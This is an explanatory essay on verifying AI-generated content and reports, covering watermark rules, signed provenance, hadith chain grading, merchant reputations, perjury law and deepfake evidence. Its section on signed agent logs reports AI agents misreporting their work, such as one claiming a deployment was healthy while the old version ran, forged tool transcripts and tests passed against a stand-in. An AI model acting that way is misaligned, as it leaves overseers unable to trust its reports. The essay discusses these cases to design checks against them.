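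A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and the European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The code is based on the premise that no single technique is good enough. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that most content therefore needs both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, so that one layer may survive if the other is lost. Plain text cannot carry metadata and needs only one layer. IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that currently meets the metadata requirement. Signatories must also offer detectors, normally free of charge, and must make watermark detection work across companies by 2 February 2027.

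The exemptions are wide. Deployers do not have to label AI text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, and providers do not have to mark the results of standard editing. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out the odd result that a newspaper can publish a wholly AI-written article without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread may carry a hidden mark. The rule makes more sense as one about responsibility, because an editor who answers for an article gives readers someone to hold accountable, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the exemption is harder to justify if the editor reviews articles as quickly as some people approve AI agents' reports.

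### Adoption, and how people respond to labels

Watermarking has spread quickly among the big AI companies. Google's Gemini has watermarked its text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, and Google and OpenAI use SynthID for images (Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026)). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control the randomness of word choice.

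Watermarks do not seem to make the writing worse. Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in how often they gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, says quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

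Ordinary readers still have trouble seeing these labels and watermarks. Anyone can use Anthropic's checker for files, but its text detector is open only to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and fact-checkers, and to some businesses. One reason to limit access is that a forger who could query a detector without limit could keep editing until the mark disappeared. Platforms have been another obstacle. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social media services, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. The test used only one video, and platforms may do better now because the EU duties began ten months later.

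Labelling headlines "AI-generated" makes people believe them less, but does little to help readers tell true ones from false ones. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain. People rated headlines with the label as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that engagement also drops sharply once people know that media is AI-made. If so, publishers have a commercial reason to use the editorial exemption whenever they can.

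### Stolen keys, photographed screens and unmarked models

Someone who steals a signing key can sign anything, and the signature will pass every check. In 2010 the Russian firm ElcomSoft extracted the keys that Canon cameras used for an earlier authentication system, and produced fake pictures that Canon's own verification accepted as genuine, including one of the Statue of Liberty holding a sickle. An authority can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, and trusted time-stamps then help to keep the owner's earlier photographs credible, because they prove that those were signed before the key was stolen. Neither measure helps people who were fooled before the theft was discovered. C2PA certificates now record how well a product protects its key, so a court or newsroom can ask for a higher level of protection than a casual reader would.

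A forger can get a valid credential for a fake image without stealing anything, by displaying a fake flood on a good monitor and photographing it with a camera that signs its pictures. The credential accurately records that the camera took this picture at this time, but the hash and signature cannot show that the subject was a monitor. A camera that also measured depth could detect a flat screen, though a forger might still fool it with a three-dimensional set.

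Watermarks are easier to avoid with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The text watermark described above is added when the program chooses between candidate words, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can skip that step. Ferrara concludes that watermarks can help in controlled settings but people can remove, weaken or bypass them in open ones. A law that imposes fines for leaving out the watermark is much easier to enforce against a company than against an anonymous forger.

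Distrust of photographs without credentials becomes a bigger problem as credentials spread. If 2% of genuine photographs carry them, a missing credential means almost nothing. If 95% do and no fakes do, a missing credential lowers the probability that a photograph is genuine from 50% to about 5%. That inference would be right on average but unfair to the honest people behind the other 5% of genuine photographs, who might have an old phone or a good reason to hide who they are. Anyone embarrassed by such a photograph could also dismiss it as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. C2PA does not want media without credentials to become second-class, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust them.

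### Signed logs of what AI agents do

Suppose an AI agent changes a program, has a separate server run the tests, and reports that they all passed. The agent's signature on that report would add little. If the server instead signed the hash of the code it received, the list of tests it ran and the results, an overseer could compare that hash with that of the code now in use. This comparison would have exposed the agent that reported its work "deployed and healthy" while the live service was still running the old version.

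Signatures from the tools would also make forged transcripts, like those from the Hugging Face incident, easy to catch, because an agent cannot fake a tool's signed reply without the tool's key. If the overseer also numbers the entries and publishes the root of the log at regular intervals, nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. One computer can check thousands of signatures a second, so every action could be checked this way, leaving people to investigate the failures.

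Approvals could go into the same log. If a manager signs the hash of a plan, nobody can later swap in a different plan and claim the manager agreed to it. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose a similar system for online publishing, in which a signed chain records which of four levels of human supervision a piece of AI content received. But the recorded level is itself testimony. A publisher could sign a claim of close supervision after a ten-second glance, and the signature would still be valid.

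The test server has the same limitation. If the tests use a stand-in for the real service, as one agent's did, the server's signed statement that "all tests passed" can be true even though the program freezes when someone uses it.

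## Track records: graded transmitters and merchants' reputations

A valid signature shows who made a report, but the reader still needs to know how often that source has been right. In the Middle Ages, Muslim scholars compiled files on the thousands of people who had passed on sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, and Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean wrote to one another about agents who cheated. Both kinds of record helped people predict whether a source would be accurate. The merchants' letters also gave agents a reason to stay honest, because those with a bad reputation lost business.

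### How hadith scholars graded transmitters

In the two centuries after Muhammad's death in 632, people used hadith, reports of what he said and did, to settle questions of law, worship and politics. This gave many people a motive to invent hadith. Scholars came to demand an isnad, a chain naming everyone who had passed the report on, and then judged each person in it. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes this method and then applies it to AI.

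The biographical files recorded grades for transmitters' integrity (whether they would lie) and precision (how accurately they remembered and repeated what they heard). New evidence could raise or lower a grade. A transmitter could also be graded reliable on one teacher's hadith and weak on another's.

To grade a hadith, a scholar first looked for gaps in its chain of transmitters. A missing link made the hadith weak, however reliable the remaining transmitters were. A complete chain got the grade of its least reliable transmitter. The main grades were sound, good, weak and fabricated. A second, independent chain could raise a hadith's grade. Scholars also examined the content, since a hadith with a perfect chain might still contradict what they had good reason to believe.

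The weakest-link rule is easy to apply because it needs no numbers, but it gives only an upper limit on a chain's reliability. If four transmitters each repeat a saying correctly 95% of the time, the chain gets the same grade as any one of them, yet the saying gets through all four intact only 81% of the time. The rule is more accurate when one person is much worse than the rest. With three transmitters at 99% and one at 80%, the saying arrives intact 78% of the time, close to the weakest transmitter's 80%.

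### One chain, from Malik back to Aisha

Malik ibn Anas, an 8th-century jurist in Medina, recorded a story about a couple, Abu Hudhayfa and Sahla, and their adopted son, Salim. When a Qur'anic verse required Muslims to name adopted sons after their real fathers, Salim became an unrelated man living in Sahla's home. She asked the Prophet what to do, and he told her to give Salim her milk five times, which would make him her "milk son" and let him come and go. Aisha, one of the Prophet's wives, later used the same method for men she wished to receive. His other wives refused, saying the Prophet had made an exception for Salim alone.

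Malik got the story from Ibn Shihab al-Zuhri, who got it from Urwa ibn al-Zubayr, Aisha's nephew. Motzki, in *Analysing Muslim Traditions*, compares the versions that Malik's students passed on. In two of them the chain stops at Urwa, who was born after the Prophet died, so it has a gap by the classical rules. A third student, Abd al-Razzaq, adds "from Aisha". Motzki thinks this was an honest correction, though it looks like a repair to improve the grade. Two other students of Zuhri also named Aisha as the source for Sahla's story, and Abd al-Razzaq left hundreds of other defective chains as they were.

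The versions from those two students survive in Abd al-Razzaq's own collection, so they are not independent evidence in his favor. Al-Bukhari's 9th-century collection helps, because it has the start of the story, with Aisha's name, through another student of Zuhri.

Motzki's best argument that nobody in the chain invented the story is that both Zuhri and Urwa disapproved of the practice. People usually forge an authority to support their own views, so a report that embarrasses its transmitter is stronger evidence than one that suits him. Motzki adds that Umm Salama, a wife of the Prophet and an old opponent of Aisha's, is said to have disputed only whether the Prophet's ruling applied to anyone else. He concludes that the event probably took place.

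### Whether the chains were real

A chain of transmitters is itself testimony, and people could invent it along with the saying. *Deconstruction of the Common Link Theory* (Junus et al., 2025) recounts how Joseph Schacht, in his 1950 book on the origins of Islamic law, argued that chains had been extended backwards in time. In his view, jurists first credited a doctrine to a recent authority, then to one of the Prophet's companions, and finally to the Prophet himself, each time to trump an opponent.

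Motzki works out how Schacht would have explained the story of Salim. On this account, critics of the Medinan jurists made up the report of Aisha's practice after Zuhri's death. The jurists answered with the other wives' refusal, the critics replied with a ruling from the Prophet, and someone combined all three in about the 760s. Zuhri and Urwa would then have had nothing to do with the story.

Gautier Juynboll concentrated on the "common link", the earliest person from whom several chains branch out. According to Motzki, in *Methods of Dating*, Juynboll thought that this person had written the text and forged the names before his own. *The common link theory in hadith* points out that Muslim critics had known about common links since the second Islamic century but had not drawn this conclusion. Motzki replies that a common link may have been the first person to collect and teach hadith systematically,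 so that his pupils' versions survived and others were lost. He also compares the wording of each version with its chain. If versions that share a transmitter also share small peculiarities of wording, their chains are probably real, because a forger would have had to fake the whole pattern.

This comparison needs many surviving versions, and there are too few for the earliest links in the chain. Shoemaker's *In search of ‘Urwa’s Sīra* accepts that scholars can often trace stories about the Prophet's life to Zuhri, but finds the further step to Urwa generally unconvincing. The case for Salim's story has a similar weakness. Several versions support the link to Zuhri, but the links to Urwa and Aisha depend mostly on judgements about motive.

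Comparing versions closely can also count against a hadith. In *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah's Marital Age*, Little collected every available version of a famous report about how old Aisha was when she married. He concluded that all of them probably go back to Urwa's son Hisham, who put the report into circulation in Iraq between 754 and 765. Some later scholars replaced Hisham's chain with names from their own cities or families, so one man's report came to look like several independent ones. The hadith critics rejected some versions and accepted others, apparently without thoroughly checking where they came from.

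If Little is right, accurate files on the people named in those chains offered no protection against forgery, because those people had never transmitted the report. Grading also gave forgers a reason to choose respected names. In an AI system, a signed log of each step would prevent this kind of false attribution.

### Merchants who wrote about one another's agents

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from North Africa and Sicily who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the 11th century. Historians know them mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded papers that might contain the name of God. A trader in Fustat, now part of Cairo, would send goods to an agent in Palermo. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, much like the agent in Alexandria who invented a storm.

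The economist Avner Greif argued in 1989 that the Maghribi traders kept their agents honest by sharing news, so an agent who cheated one trader could expect to lose the others' business. In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), Greif estimates that about 15% of the content of the traders' letters concerns other traders' behaviour. Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money, complained that nobody had been repudiated as much as he had and that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters.

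Khalluf ben Musa, in Palermo, sold another man's pepper at a low price because he feared arousing suspicion. He later sold his own for more and shared the gain, though no law required it. Greif thinks Khalluf was protecting his reputation. If so, an honest agent had to give up some of his own profit because he looked as if he might have cheated.

Greif's theory also explains why merchants would shun an agent who had cheated other merchants but not them. An agent who has already lost his reputation has less to lose by cheating again, so each merchant is safer hiring someone else.

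### When honesty pays

Suppose an agent earns 1 in each period that he stays honest. A fraud would bring him an extra 5 once, after which nobody would hire him. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of earning 1 in the next period. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the trade may end. The future earnings he would lose are worth

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ ÷ (1 − δ)

He stays honest if this is at least 5, so δ must be at least 5/6. If he is perfectly patient and worries only that the trade might end, the chance of it ending must be no more than one in six per period.

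The table shows how the requirement changes if fewer people respond to a fraud or fewer frauds come to light.

| After a fraud | Expected loss per period | Lowest δ that keeps him honest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds out and drops him | 1 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Everyone drops him, but only half of frauds come to light | 0.5 | 10/11, or 91% |
| Only the victim, who provides a quarter of his income, drops him | 0.25 | 20/21, or 95% |
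| He starts again at once under a new name | 0 | None is high enough |

Sharing news therefore makes honesty worthwhile even for agents who are less patient or whose trade is less secure. But someone still has to check. If no merchant had ever learned the real price of pepper in Palermo, the letters would have contained no news of fraud.

### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, objected that the traders did not need to police themselves because they had courts. They could go to Jewish courts first and then to Muslim ones, and the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Punishment by a whole group also requires news to reach every member quickly and accurately, which is much harder than one merchant remembering who cheated him. In the published version (2011), they found no example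 that proved a closed coalition existed. They saw a looser network of trusted associates who relied on both reputation and courts, as European merchants did.

Greif answered that he had never denied the use of courts. The secondary works his critics cited, he wrote, contained only four disputes with agents in Jewish courts and no actual disputes in Muslim courts. Some of the argument was about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie described Abun's accusers as speaking in a court of law, but Greif pointed out that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered.

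In another case, Yaqub ibn Allan, in Fustat, complained to a court several times about his Tunisian agent, Yahya, without result. He then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west". Yahya reported that people had turned hostile and that those who owed money were withholding it. Edwards and Ogilvie thought the case showed the courts at work, and noted that the debts were owed to the estate of Yahya's late father. Greif thought that distinction irrelevant and read the case as evidence that Yahya worried more about his neighbours than about a court order.

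Greif also compared the Maghribi traders with merchants in 12th-century Genoa, who he thinks relied more on courts. Among the Maghribis, 71% of regular traders worked both as merchants and as agents for others, compared with 21% in Genoa. He would expect this difference if a trader's own business served as a bond for his honesty. By his count, Muslims made up at most 1.8% of the Maghribis' partners and agents, while outsiders handled at least 18.3% of the value that the Genoese sent abroad through agents. These two shares are hard to compare, because the first is a share of people and covers only Muslims, while the second is a share of value and covers all outsiders. Shared language and family ties could also explain why the Maghribis preferred one another.

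There is good evidence that traders acted on one another's reputations, and both sides now accept that they also used courts. Goldberg, a historian who has written a book on these merchants, describes them using gossip and the law to manage distant agents. It is much less certain whether a single, clearly bounded group punished cheats. Neither side has figures for how often agents cheated, so nobody can say how much more honest the letters made them.

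The news could also be wrong or unfair. Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, writes that Abun cleared his name but had little success winning back associates. The leader of the Jewish community in North Africa reassured Yahya that people remembered his accuser's earlier false claims, which shows why accusers need track records too.

Merchants who did not belong to the same community could instead make promises on their faith (*fides*) and law. Two Muslims and a Christian did so in Majorca in 1243, in a contract forming a partnership to trade with Tunis. Hancock (2025), in *The Relativity of fides*, found such language in 161 of 1,432 contracts from Majorca and Barcelona. She argues that each merchant was pledging his standing among his own people, who could punish him if he broke his word. The contracts do not show whether merchants kept these promises. The pledge would have been worthless from someone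 whose community could not recognise him.

### New names and personhood credentials

A Maghribi trader could not easily become someone else, because others knew his family, his birthplace and his accent, but opening a new online account takes a minute. If a cheat can do this for nothing, he keeps the 5 and loses no future income, as in the last row of the table.

One remedy is to treat newcomers badly. Suppose every new agent has to work for six periods without pay. With δ at 0.95, losing those six periods' earnings costs a cheat about 5.03, just enough to outweigh the gain from the fraud. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick pointed out in 2001 that honest newcomers lose these earnings too. The remedy also fails if one operator can prepare accounts in advance. AI makes that easy, since one person can run thousands of accounts that behave well for months and praise one another.

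Another remedy is to limit how many names a person can have. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government, would check that each applicant was a real person and give her only one credential. The holder could prove to a website that she had a credential without revealing who she was. The site would see the same pseudonym whenever she returned, so it could ban her permanently, but two sites could not tell that their pseudonyms belonged to the same person.

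This would make it much harder for one operator to pose as many people. But people could sell or lend their credentials, and someone who qualified with several issuers might hold more than one. The privacy protection would also weaken reputation, since news of a fraud on one site would not follow the cheat to the next, whereas news of Abun's alleged embezzlement followed him from port to port. Letting sites compare names would fix this, but it would also let them track everyone else.

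For AI reports, the credential can show that a distinct person is behind an agent, which gives others someone to ban or complain to. But the same person may run an accurate model today and an inaccurate one tomorrow, so the credential cannot show how accurate the agent is, and a record of accuracy has to be tied to the system that wrote the report.

### Raja's test on textbook claims

Raja keeps that kind of record by treating each program or model in an AI pipeline as a transmitter. A claim might pass from a textbook through a program that extracts the text, a model that summarises it and another that writes an answer. A register holds a grade for each transmitter in each subject. The chain gets the worst grade among its transmitters, and a step that left no record makes the chain weak.

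Raja adjusts the rule for models that rewrite what they receive. A program that extracts text can only lose information, but a model with prior knowledge of physics may correct an error or introduce one. Similarly, hadith scholars often held people who paraphrased a saying to a stricter standard than those who repeated its exact words.

A separate check compares the content of a claim with what the system has already stored. If a new page gives a photon's momentum as h/λ and an older one gives momentum as mass times velocity, the system sends the conflict to a person, who can note that each formula is right in its own domain.

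To test the grading, Raja took 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and corrupted some of them by flipping signs, swapping digits or dropping the word "not". The system had access to the results of audits but not the list of corruptions.

| Transmitter | Fault rate Raja set | Grade after audits, across 5 subjects and 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Current text extractor | 1% | Reliable in all 50 cases |
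| Good processing model | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 |
| Weak processing model | 15% | Rejected in 49, weak in 1 |
| Old text extractor | 18% | Never graded |

The system held back every claim that had passed through a rejected transmitter, which came to 4,057 claims, or 29% of those in the test. Most of these were probably sound, because the weak model corrupted only about 15% of what it handled. Losing so many sound claims may be acceptable when checking drug doses, but it is a serious drawback for an encyclopedia.

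The worst transmitter did not get a bad grade because, Raja says, too few of its claims appeared in the grading data. This is puzzling, since he also says he assigned extractors to claims at random with equal chances, which should have made the old extractor as common as the new one. A hurried user could easily mistake the lack of a bad grade for a good sign. Raja advises operators to monitor how much evidence they have for each transmitter in each subject.

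Two other tests were inconclusive. In one, Raja compared his method with one that relied on a model's stated confidence, to see whether his released fewer corrupted claims when both released the same share of claims. But his system never released more than 4.8% of claims in this comparison, because its content checker mainly compared words and left most sentences undecided. None of the released claims was corrupted, though the test included a simulated human reviewer who never made a mistake. Raja used a formula to generate the confidence scores before he corrupted anything, so the scores could not have reflected the faults, and the test doesn't show how useful a real model's confidence would be.

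Neither stricter nor looser grading rules solved the problem. In a separate series of runs, as Raja required more adverse evidence before lowering a grade, the share of claims released rose from 7.1% to 10%, but the number of transmitters graded correctly fell from two of four to none.

### Whether a record survives an update or a new task

A track record can show which of two equally knowledgeable sources is more reliable. Suppose two AI models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 factual questions. On the other 40, the first model guesses wrongly on 20 and responds "I don't know" to the rest, so it gives 80 answers, of which 75% are right. The second guesses wrongly on only two, so it gives 62 answers, of which 97% are right. A user cannot tell from a single confident answer which kind of model wrote it, but a record of past answers would show the difference.

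That record would cover only one kind of task. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a date may still claim to have read files it never opened, so its reports on its own work would need a separate record. Raja's grades by subject partly address this, but each grade requires its own evidence. A company that used four models for ten kinds of task and replaced each model every three months would need to build 160 new records a year.

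Hadith scholars faced a milder form of the same problem. When a transmitter's memory failed in old age, they tried to separate what people heard from him before the decline from what they heard after it. Raja goes further and treats each new version of a model as a new transmitter with no grade. This is safer than carrying over the previous version's reputation, because an update can change a model's behaviour in a day. The old record still gives some idea of what to expect from the same developer, but the new version still needs to be tested.

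The rule depends on knowing when a model has been updated. If a company changes a model but not its version name, Raja's register keeps a grade that may no longer be accurate. He recommends retesting such models on a fixed schedule. Companies could also sign each answer with an identifier for the exact model and settings that produced it, which would at least let users keep separate records. Users would still have to trust the company to give the right identifier.

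An update also weakens the incentive to be honest that merchants had, because a model that its developer will retire next month has no future trade to lose. The developer can still have that incentive, but only if customers discover enough of the false reports, trace them to the company and are willing to go elsewhere.

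## Oaths, penalties and cross-examination in court

A merchant who could lose future trade had a reason to stay honest, but many witnesses have no such stake. A court may have to hear a stranger, a bankrupt, or a thief who hopes to escape the gallows by accusing someone else. Courts therefore threaten liars with penalties and let the other side question witnesses. In England the threats proved too weak at least twice, and Parliament and the judges responded by changing what counted as proof.

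### How large the penalty must be

As with a gentleman's honour, lying is a bad bargain when the chance of exposure times the loss is greater than the gain. A state can choose the size of the loss, so the condition is more useful the other way round:

penalty > gain ÷ chance of detection

If courts catch 5% of lies, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain to deter lying. A witness who would gain £10 from a lie must face a penalty of more than £200.

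Penalties cannot rise without limit. Poor people cannot pay large fines, and juries hesitate to convict when the punishment seems too harsh. Courts also sometimes mistake honest witnesses for liars. If they punish 5% of liars and 1% of honest witnesses, lying adds only four percentage points to the risk of punishment, so the penalty must exceed 25 times the gain to deter it. For a gain of £10, that means a penalty of more than £250. An honest witness would then expect to lose at least £2.50 each time he testifies, and may prefer not to. Catching more liars is better than punishing them harder, because the penalty can then be smaller.

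A religious oath gave believers a reason to tell the truth even when no one could check their testimony. They believed that God detected every lie and could punish it for eternity, so no earthly gain was worth lying for. The oath did not bind people without this belief, which was one of Locke's reasons for refusing to tolerate atheists. In *Omichund v Barker* (1744), English judges accepted evidence from Hindu witnesses who had sworn according to their own custom, because the witnesses also believed in a god who punished falsehood.

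But the law never relied fully on oaths. English courts did not let the parties to most civil cases testify until 1851, or let most criminal defendants testify on oath until 1898, largely because they thought the temptation to lie was too great. These rules kept out perjury but also silenced the people who often knew most. Modern experiments suggest that a solemn promise does have some effect on honesty. *Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet et al., 2019) found that signing an oath halved the number of lies when the instructions called false statements lies, and had less effect when the wording was neutral. However, the participants had only small sums at stake, while people testifying in court could lose an inheritance or their lives.

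Earthly penalties were modest by comparison. A statute of 1563 set the penalty for perjury at £20 and six months in prison, with the pillory for anyone who could not pay. If a perjurer had a 5% chance of being caught, the fine alone would deter only lies worth less than £1 to him. Convictions were also hard to get, partly because courts wanted more than one witness to the perjury.

### The Statute of Frauds

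By the 17th century, English courts enforced many spoken promises. Suppose Ann claims Ben promised to pay his brother's debt, and two of her friends swear they heard him. Ben cannot testify because he is a party, and nobody can prove that a conversation did not take place.

Wills had the same weakness. In a 1676 case, a widow named Mrs Cole produced nine witnesses to say that on his deathbed her elderly husband had replaced his written will with a spoken one that left her everything. Most turned out to be lying, and she had put them up to it. The following year Parliament passed an Act "for Prevention of Frauds and Perjuries", now known as the Statute of Frauds.

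The Act made it much harder to prove a spoken will. It also stopped courts from enforcing certain contracts without a note signed by the person being sued or his agent. These included sales of land, promises to pay another person's debt, and agreements that would take more than a year to carry out. Sales of goods for £10 or more also needed a signed note, unless the buyer had made a part payment or accepted some of the goods. Ann would now have to forge Ben's signature, which others could compare with his real one.

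The Act required more than a witness's word in cases where a lie was profitable and writing was easy, rather than trying to make witnesses more honest. The drawback was that if Ben really had made the promise, he could escape it because nobody had written it down. Judges soon made exceptions, for instance when one side had already carried out part of a land deal. In 1885 the jurist James Fitzjames Stephen complained that the section on goods mostly helped people to break their word. Parliament repealed much of the Act in 1954 but kept the rule for guarantees of other people's debts. By then, Ben could have given his own side of the story in court. There are no reliable counts of perjury before and after 1677, so the argument that the Act reduced perjury is based on how the Act worked, not on measured results.

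### False accusers and defence lawyers

From 1692 the government paid £40 to those who secured the conviction of a highway robber. For much of the time between 1720 and the early 1750s it added £100 for robberies in or near London, bringing the total to several years' wages for a labourer. In *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003), the legal historian John Langbein argues that these rewards encouraged false accusations and helped to bring lawyers into the criminal trial.

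The accused was badly placed to expose a lie. He could not testify on oath, he often waited for his trial in jail, and in ordinary felony cases he had no lawyer to question witnesses for him. In 1732 a London crowd killed John Waller as he stood in the pillory for falsely accusing a man in the hope of a reward. In 1754 Joshua Kidden was hanged for a robbery that never happened, on the evidence of a gang led by Stephen Macdaniel. Later that year a constable named Joseph Cox exposed the gang, which had lured two youths into robbing one of its own members and then prosecuted them.

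Prosecutors also relied on accomplices who gave evidence in return for their freedom. An accomplice who would otherwise hang could save his life by accusing someone else, and no penalty for perjury could outweigh that.

In Langbein's account, judges responded in two ways. From the 1730s they let defence lawyers cross-examine prosecution witnesses, though the lawyers could not address the jury until 1836. By the middle of the century, judges at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, were also telling juries to acquit when nothing else supported an accomplice's evidence. In 1788 the judges decided that a jury could lawfully convict on an accomplice's word alone, and the requirement was reduced to a warning to juries about such evidence.

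Historians disagree about how much the rewards explain the judges' decision to let the lawyers in. The judges left no statement of their reasons, so Langbein infers them from the timing and the scandals. Stephan Landsman describes English courts as becoming contentious more gradually. Both historians depend on printed trial reports, which often leave out what the lawyers did. By J. M. Beattie's count, only a small minority of Old Bailey defendants had counsel before the 1780s, so most people accused by a thief-taker would still have faced him without a lawyer.

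Langbein doubts that the lawyers made trials more accurate overall. Their job was to win, whether that meant exposing the truth or hiding it, and wealthy defendants could afford better lawyers. Parliament dealt with the incentive more directly in 1818 by abolishing the fixed rewards.

### What cross-examination can expose

Cross-examination lets an opponent test whether a witness saw badly, remembered wrongly, spoke ambiguously or lied. The hearsay rule protects this opportunity by excluding most second-hand statements, since the people who made them are not in court to be questioned. The exceptions mostly cover statements that courts consider more reliable, such as a firm's routine records or an admission that harms the speaker.

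Cross-examination is most useful when the questioner has something to compare the answers with. At a murder trial in Illinois in 1858, a witness said he had seen the fatal blow by the light of a high moon. Abraham Lincoln, for the defence, had him repeat this, then produced an almanac showing that the moon had been close to setting.

When people have no record to check testimony against, they often rely on how the witness looks and sounds, and they are bad at telling lies from truth this way. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 people. On average, they accepted 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. The likelihood ratio of "he seemed honest" is therefore 61/53, or about 1.15, which raises a 50% belief that a statement is true to only 54%. Police officers and judges did no better than students.

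Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had better results with a technique closer to Lincoln's. They taught some police trainees to hold back what they knew about a staged theft until the suspect had committed to a story. The trained interviewers told liars from truth-tellers 85% of the time, and the untrained interviewers 56%. Hostile questioning alone can do harm. When Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne (2003) cross-examined five- and six-year-olds about a visit to a police station, most of the children changed some of their answers, including correct ones.

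### Whether people can recognise a fake

Recordings used to supply some of the outside evidence that cross-examination needs. US courts admit a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, then let the jury decide whether it is. This assumes that jurors can recognise a fake, or at least know when they are guessing.

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested whether 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, could tell authentic material from AI-generated material. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the participants judged 28 images, videos, audio clips and pieces of text and did slightly worse than chance. They were at chance on images and audio, where they tended to accept fakes, and below chance on video and text, where they tended to reject authentic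 items. Legal training did not help. Participants were most confident about the type of material they judged worst, so asking jurors how sure they are would not help much in telling whether they are right.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found much the same for news articles. Their 1,054 participants could not reliably tell a model's text from a person's. A juror is now almost as likely to think that a fake video "looks real" as a genuine one, but a court can also ask where an item came from and who has handled it.

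Software is not yet a substitute. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) describes a Canadian project, co-directed by Maura Grossman, whose tool has several detection algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated. The tool did well in the laboratory, but in both of the real situations where Grossman tried it, the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

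### Rules 707 and 901(c), and the Iowa ruling

US federal rulemakers have drafted two rules on AI evidence but adopted neither. Draft Rule 707 covers output that a party openly presents as AI-generated. The current version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional cases. Furman's committee suggests that judges ask whether anyone can reproduce the output, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the opponent can get access to it. The answers can give an opponent grounds to challenge the output when there is nobody to cross-examine.

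Draft Rule 901(c) sets a two-step test for suspected deepfakes. The party who calls an item fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from someone who recognises the scene would not ordinarily be enough at this second step, since a good fake could fool that person too.

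*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a proposed list of eight kinds of evidence that could satisfy the first step, including inconsistent timestamps and a missing original file. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern what anyone can see or hear in the item itself. Wang and his co-authors would make the first step easier to satisfy by requiring only a specific reason to suspect AI. This would help a defendant who cannot afford a forensic expert, but it would also make delaying tactics easier.

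The committee has been slow partly because it has seen few cases. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied to a January 2026 survey had seen a recording challenged as a deepfake, though the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge recalled a Texas case in which an informant gave the government a fabricated recording that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the informant was convicted of obstructing justice. Like Macdaniel, the informant had got someone indicted with false evidence, but nobody has established that AI made the recording.

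In August the judiciary asked for public comment on other evidence rules, but U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) included neither of these. The committee heard from technical experts in October, including an OpenAI policy lawyer who did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

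State courts have had to rely on existing rules. In *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on 9 October 2026, a woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her as she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video, and the defence argued that AI could have fabricated it. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the court upheld the conviction because her identification was sufficient and the defence had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

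Rule 901(c) would probably have led to the same result, because the defence could not have passed the first step. The outcome might differ if a defendant could point to signs of editing. A witness who recognises a room or a tattoo provides weaker evidence when a forger could have copied it from photographs.

### Canada's guidance to judges

The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance of October 2026 is not binding, and it applies existing law instead of adding to it. It tells judges to treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions, and warns them not to trust their own eyes or treat a detector's result as conclusive (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

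Its most practical advice is to ask who can vouch for the evidence. A witness who received a video from someone else can show that she has the file, but she cannot vouch for what it shows. If AI helped to write a witness statement, the judge should ask whether the person who signed it can explain the basis for each claim and separate what she knows from what the software wrote. The judge could also ask her the Savona notary's question, "How do you know?"

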